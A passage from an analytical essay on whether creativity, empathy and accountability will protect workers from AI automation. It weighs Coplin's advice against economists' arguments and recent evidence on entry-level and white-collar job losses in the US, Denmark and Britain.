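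Coplin repeated his list of three skills in an article for Jisc in July 2019. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, replied in *Future perfect* (2019) with a more basic objection, that machines can be creative too, can make decisions and "can even decide what's important". Downes thought Coplin had a point, but said it was not yet clear where people fitted in, and asked why we train people for jobs at all.

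Downes's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2019. Generative AI writes stories, makes pictures and designs software, and Claude has been getting better at choosing what to try next in a research project, which is very close to what Coplin meant by creativity. Human originality may still earn a premium if thousands of companies ask the same model the same question and get similar answers. That would reward people with unusual ideas, but it is a lot to expect of every school leaver.

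The last part of Coplin's definition, being able to explain what you want, will probably hold up better. A machine can generate a hundred designs for a library, but the people who will use it still have to decide what sort of library they want. However good machines become at judging designs, that decision belongs to the users because the library is theirs. This is a reason to teach everyone to think clearly about what they want. The skill is less obviously a source of jobs, since a company doesn't need many people to decide its goals.

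British educators still give much the same advice. *Transforming higher education learning, assessment and engagement in the AI revolution* (2025), published by the higher education think tank HEPI, recommends more attention to creativity, emotional intelligence, critical thinking and ethical reasoning. These skills are worth teaching whatever happens to the labour market, but they are less certain to protect workers from automation than they seemed in 2019.

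### Empathy and the wish for a human being

Coplin defines empathy as understanding what it is to be another person and respecting them. He told FE News that it would matter because "humans will only ever deal with other humans", even if machines are involved. But plenty of people will deal with a machine if it is convenient or good company, and Coplin's own evidence to Parliament three years earlier contradicts his claim. He told the committee that Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations with teenagers about celebrities and gossip, and he expected artificial agents to transform call centres.

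Coplin's claim covers both the skill of working out what someone feels and finding the right thing to say, and the role of being the person who cares. A machine may learn the skill well, but a patient or a grieving relative may want a human in the role even if a machine would choose better words. One way to separate the two is to show people the same comforting message and tell half of them that a person wrote it and half that a machine did. If the supposed author makes no difference, people only wanted the words, whereas if they value the message more when they think a person wrote it, some demand for people will remain even if machines write perfectly.

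Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, has already made plans along these lines. He regularly uses AI to find health services for elderly and vulnerable patients. He told O'Brien and Sanders that it could soon replace him, although he knows that human connection matters in his work. If it does, he plans to start a service that escorts patients between medical appointments, especially those who have been sedated and have no family to collect them. He expects that job to last 10 or 15 years, until AI has a robot's body. The job depends on his being physically present, and it may not pay as well as social work, because employers often pay little for social skills, as Michael Osborne told the committee.

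### Accountability and checking the answer

Coplin's third skill is the judgement to question an algorithm's answer and take responsibility for acting on it. In 2016 he mainly wanted the makers of algorithms to be accountable, but by 2019 he was asking the same of the people who use them. In the Jisc article, as Downes quotes it, he asked which parts of his human judgement he could add to the algorithm to reach the right choice, and called this "a core skill we have to teach".

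In 2016 Blackwood asked Coplin how the person in charge of an AI system could be held responsible for its decisions if that person didn't know enough to understand it. Some lawyers are now in roughly this position. Bloch worries that those who were already bad at finding relevant cases will also be bad at using AI, and that judges will penalise them for citing cases that don't exist. Lawyers can look up a citation, but an AI's judgement is much harder to check when there is nothing to look up. The experiments on hotel reviews and medical scans showed how poorly people judge when to trust AI.

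Checking also gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its mistakes. That adds three percentage points to its accuracy. But the reviewer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and if this happens to more than about 3.2% of the right answers, the review does more harm than good. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The reviewer must also stay alert through 99 correct answers to find the one mistake, which few people can do all day.

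Some people seem to be cautious with AI when more is at stake. Reich and colleagues found that employees who saw their work as more important to others had been using AI for less time, and suggest that they may be reluctant to delegate judgement. But someone who must approve 200 decisions an hour has too little time to check them and is there mainly to take the blame. Caution counts as accountability only if employers give people the time to check an answer and the authority to reject it.

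People may still be needed to answer for decisions after they can no longer improve them, because that need comes from laws and preferences, which a better model won't change by itself. But legislators can change the law, and patients may care less about having a doctor explain things once the software is cheaper and they have grown used to it.

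## Economists who expect more job losses, and the evidence so far

A law that requires a person to answer for a decision will save some jobs, but most workers need employers to want their labour even when no law requires it. Several economists have examined whether employers will, and they are mostly less confident than Coplin, though they disagree with him about different things.

### What the 47% figure measured

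Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known number in the debate in *The Future of Employment* (2013), where they estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and on official descriptions of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

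The figure, like the British estimate they later made with Deloitte, covered only what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, but many people read it as a forecast of unemployment. It has been a poor forecast, since more Americans have jobs now than in 2013. In 2016, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn also showed that such estimates depend heavily on the method. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported, which vary a lot within an occupation, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

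Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation, but application developers and writers only about 4% each, because they expected creative work to be hard to automate. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, while most taxis still have drivers. Coplin made much the same assumption when he told people to rely on creativity and empathy. He was more hopeful than Frey and Osborne about how much work would remain, but he agreed with them about which kind, so the mistake weakens his advice as well as their estimate.

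### New tasks may not arrive in time

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo distinguish three ways technology affects demand for labour. When machines take over people's tasks, demand falls, which they call the displacement effect. When technology creates new tasks for people, demand rises, which they call the reinstatement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, and the resulting growth raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Workers as a whole gain only if the other two effects outweigh displacement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that no economic law makes this happen.

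*Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimated the first two effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35%. The paper inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. Other things can affect that share, so the exact figures deserve some scepticism.

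Even so, the second period is a problem for Coplin because it covers the age of the personal computer, his main example of a technology that augmented people. Computers did augment many people in those years, but if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, workers were also losing tasks about twice as fast as new ones appeared.

Acemoglu shares Coplin's design goal. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that developers should aim for machines that are useful to people instead of machines that imitate them. He disagrees with Coplin about whether companies will do this unprompted. He thinks American taxes favour equipment and software over workers, and the technology industry admires automation for its own sake. He therefore wants governments to change the incentives and workers to have more say. Coplin mostly tries to persuade employers that augmentation is the better business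 strategy. If Acemoglu is right about the incentives, many employers could agree with Coplin's talk and still buy software that lets them employ fewer people.

### Susskind and the limits of retraining

Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, disagrees with Coplin more deeply. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. Frictional unemployment occurs when jobs exist but people can't take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or can't see themselves doing that work. Structural unemployment occurs when there are too few jobs. Training can help with the first kind but not the second.

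Economists usually reply that there is no fixed amount of work, so a richer economy will always want more of it. Susskind accepts this but objects to the assumption that people will do the extra work. If demand for legal advice triples and software can meet all the increase, lawyers gain nothing from it. Coplin's argument about new markets depends on people doing the extra work, an assumption he has not defended.

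A good reply to Susskind is based on comparative advantage. Even if machines could do everything better than people, there would not be enough computing power to do everything at once, so it would make economic sense to use machines where their lead was greatest and employ people for the rest. This makes a complete end to work unlikely while computing power is scarce. But wages could still fall too low to cover rent, in which case the reply would be weak.

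Susskind and Coplin both expect technology to free up people's time. When Coplin discusses this free time, he doesn't explain how people without jobs would get an income. Susskind spends much of his book on that question and concludes that the state would have to provide the income.

### Autor's middle position

David Autor, also at MIT, comes closest to Coplin's view. He co-wrote the *Atlantic* essay on automation and collaboration, and in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle-Class Jobs* (2024) he argues that AI could let more people do work that now requires scarce experts. His example is the American nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. AI tools might similarly help other workers take on more expert tasks. The customer-support study, in which novices gained most from an AI assistant, fits this hope well.

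Autor presents this as something society could achieve, not as a prediction. He is also clearer than Coplin about who might lose. Satellite navigation allowed more people to drive taxis, but knowing the streets no longer commanded the same pay. Augmentation that spreads expertise helps customers and newcomers, but it may lower the wages of existing experts.

### Forecasts from an AI company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made some of the most alarming forecasts in 2025, when he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a study of chatbots in Danish workplaces, contrasts his view with Acemoglu's. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He therefore does not expect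 AI to transform the economy, and his pessimism is about who benefits from it.

Amodei's more recent warning is less specific. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. Like Coplin, he wants companies to find new sources of revenue that let them do more with their existing staff. But he suspects that job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. Coplin treats the outcome as a choice, while Amodei fears that jobs may be lost even if people choose well. Amodei sells AI, as Coplin's former employer does, and a forecast that a product will replace half the junior staff can also help sell it.

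Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not yet see AI having a significant effect on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article's headline, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, overstates the conflict, because the CEO's forecast is for the next few years and can be right even if little has happened yet.

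In September 2026 McCrory and his colleagues published three scenarios for the United States in 2030, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most of that work without AI, and unemployment rises to 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches almost 12%.

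The extreme scenario also shows why growth alone wouldn't vindicate Coplin. The economy reaches $44.4 trillion, 30% more than the $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, but workers receive 45.2% of it instead of 59.4%. Their total income is therefore about $20.1 trillion, slightly less than the $20.3 trillion they receive in the modest scenario.

Anthropic warns that the model leaves out government responses, recessions and highly capable robots. Economists including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Autor commented on a draft, but the company did not ask them to endorse it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

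### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed evidence of harm so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT launched.

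They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

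Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as did young workers elsewhere. Base pay changed little, but the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in some of these occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to distinguish occupations where users mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly work with the software. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users often handed tasks over, but showed no similar decline where they often collaborated with Claude. Among workers over 40, collaboration was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is consistent with Coplin's view that the way people use AI matters. But collaboration had no clear benefit for the youngest workers, so it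 appears neither to harm their employment nor to create jobs for them.

### Other explanations for the gap

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt beginners even without AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference. Their measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

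Education is a more serious alternative explanation. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about nine points. Perhaps the pandemic damaged students' education, or something else has gone wrong in the market for graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. That effect could be anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if something else also affects the gap.

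Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, then began losing ground to others in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back to roughly their position of 2018 and 2019. If the decline had only been a correction, it should have stopped there, but it went on for more than three years.

The national American Community Survey gives another reason for caution. It shows a gap for young workers of only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance, while the payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. The study is good evidence of a change for beginners at these companies, but weaker evidence of its size nationwide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused it.

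### Why Denmark looks different

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who actually used AI, which the American payroll records lack. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed since before ChatGPT for workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who didn't.

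Two years after the launch, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the results rule out anything larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of daily users. But about 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. These new tasks are a small-scale example of the reinstatement effect. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks at work, though Coplin had a more appealing use in mind.

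The study also offers some support for Autor. Workers who adopted chatbots were more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few workers moved to affect the average, and people who adopt new tools may also be more likely to look for better jobs.

The Danish and American findings seem easy to reconcile at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 10 of whom leave each year, and normally hires 10 beginners to replace them. If AI makes everyone 5% more productive and sales stay the same, the firm needs only about 95 people. It therefore hires five beginners instead of 10, which halves the openings for beginners even though the firm has dismissed nobody and all its employees can truthfully say that AI helps them do more.

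This explanation doesn't fully fit the Danish data. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has declined in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their hiring of beginners more than other firms. If AI were the cause, one would expect the firms using it to have cut that hiring the most.

The Danish and American results could differ for several reasons. Firms that have not adopted AI might stop hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, or because they are losing business to competitors that have. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior employee's work, but this can't fully explain the difference because a large gap had already appeared in the American payroll records by then. The Danish result is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the early decline in hiring, but it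 provides very little evidence about 2026.

### The missing office jobs

More recent American figures cover workers of all ages. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the campaign group RAISE US. The report's researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

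The 1.5 million figure is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and 33.4 million projected ones, but office employment might not have kept growing at its old rate even without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The fall of 700,000 is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a projection and happened while other employers were hiring.

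Output figures somewhat strengthen the case that AI is causing the job losses. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries had fallen 1.9% since November 2022 while output kept growing. Weak demand alone would not normally produce that combination. Coplin's forecast would not lead us to expect it either, since these industries have become more productive without adding jobs. But employment there peaked in the month ChatGPT came out, before any employer could have reorganised an office around it. Something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since kept it going.

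In Britain, where Coplin has most of his audience, the pattern among beginners looks similar. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that employment at companies whose staff were more exposed to AI had fallen by about 4.5% relative to less exposed companies, and junior employment by about 5.8%. British employers have had other reasons to hire fewer people, including a rise in their National Insurance contributions in April 2025, but that rise applied to both groups of companies, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. However, like the American study, this one measures what AI could do in a company's jobs, not whether the company used it.

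A shortage of junior jobs would eventually weaken the part of Coplin's case that has held up best, his argument that people should question an algorithm's output. Most people learn to do that in a profession by spending years on its simpler work. If employers leave that work to AI, they save money now, but in 15 years they may have few people able to check the AI's output.

### An optimistic forecast with 11 million moves

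Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. The growing occupations, many in healthcare, construction and management, could also pay more on average. Coplin told Parliament to expect something similar.

But under the same forecast, about 11 million workers would leave declining occupations for new ones, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly employers automate and how that affects demand for labour. Only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining. The declining jobs are mostly low-paid ones in offices, shops and transport, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Coplin's advice to develop creativity and empathy might help a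 redundant office clerk become a good nurse, but she would still need a nursing qualification and a way to support herself while studying.
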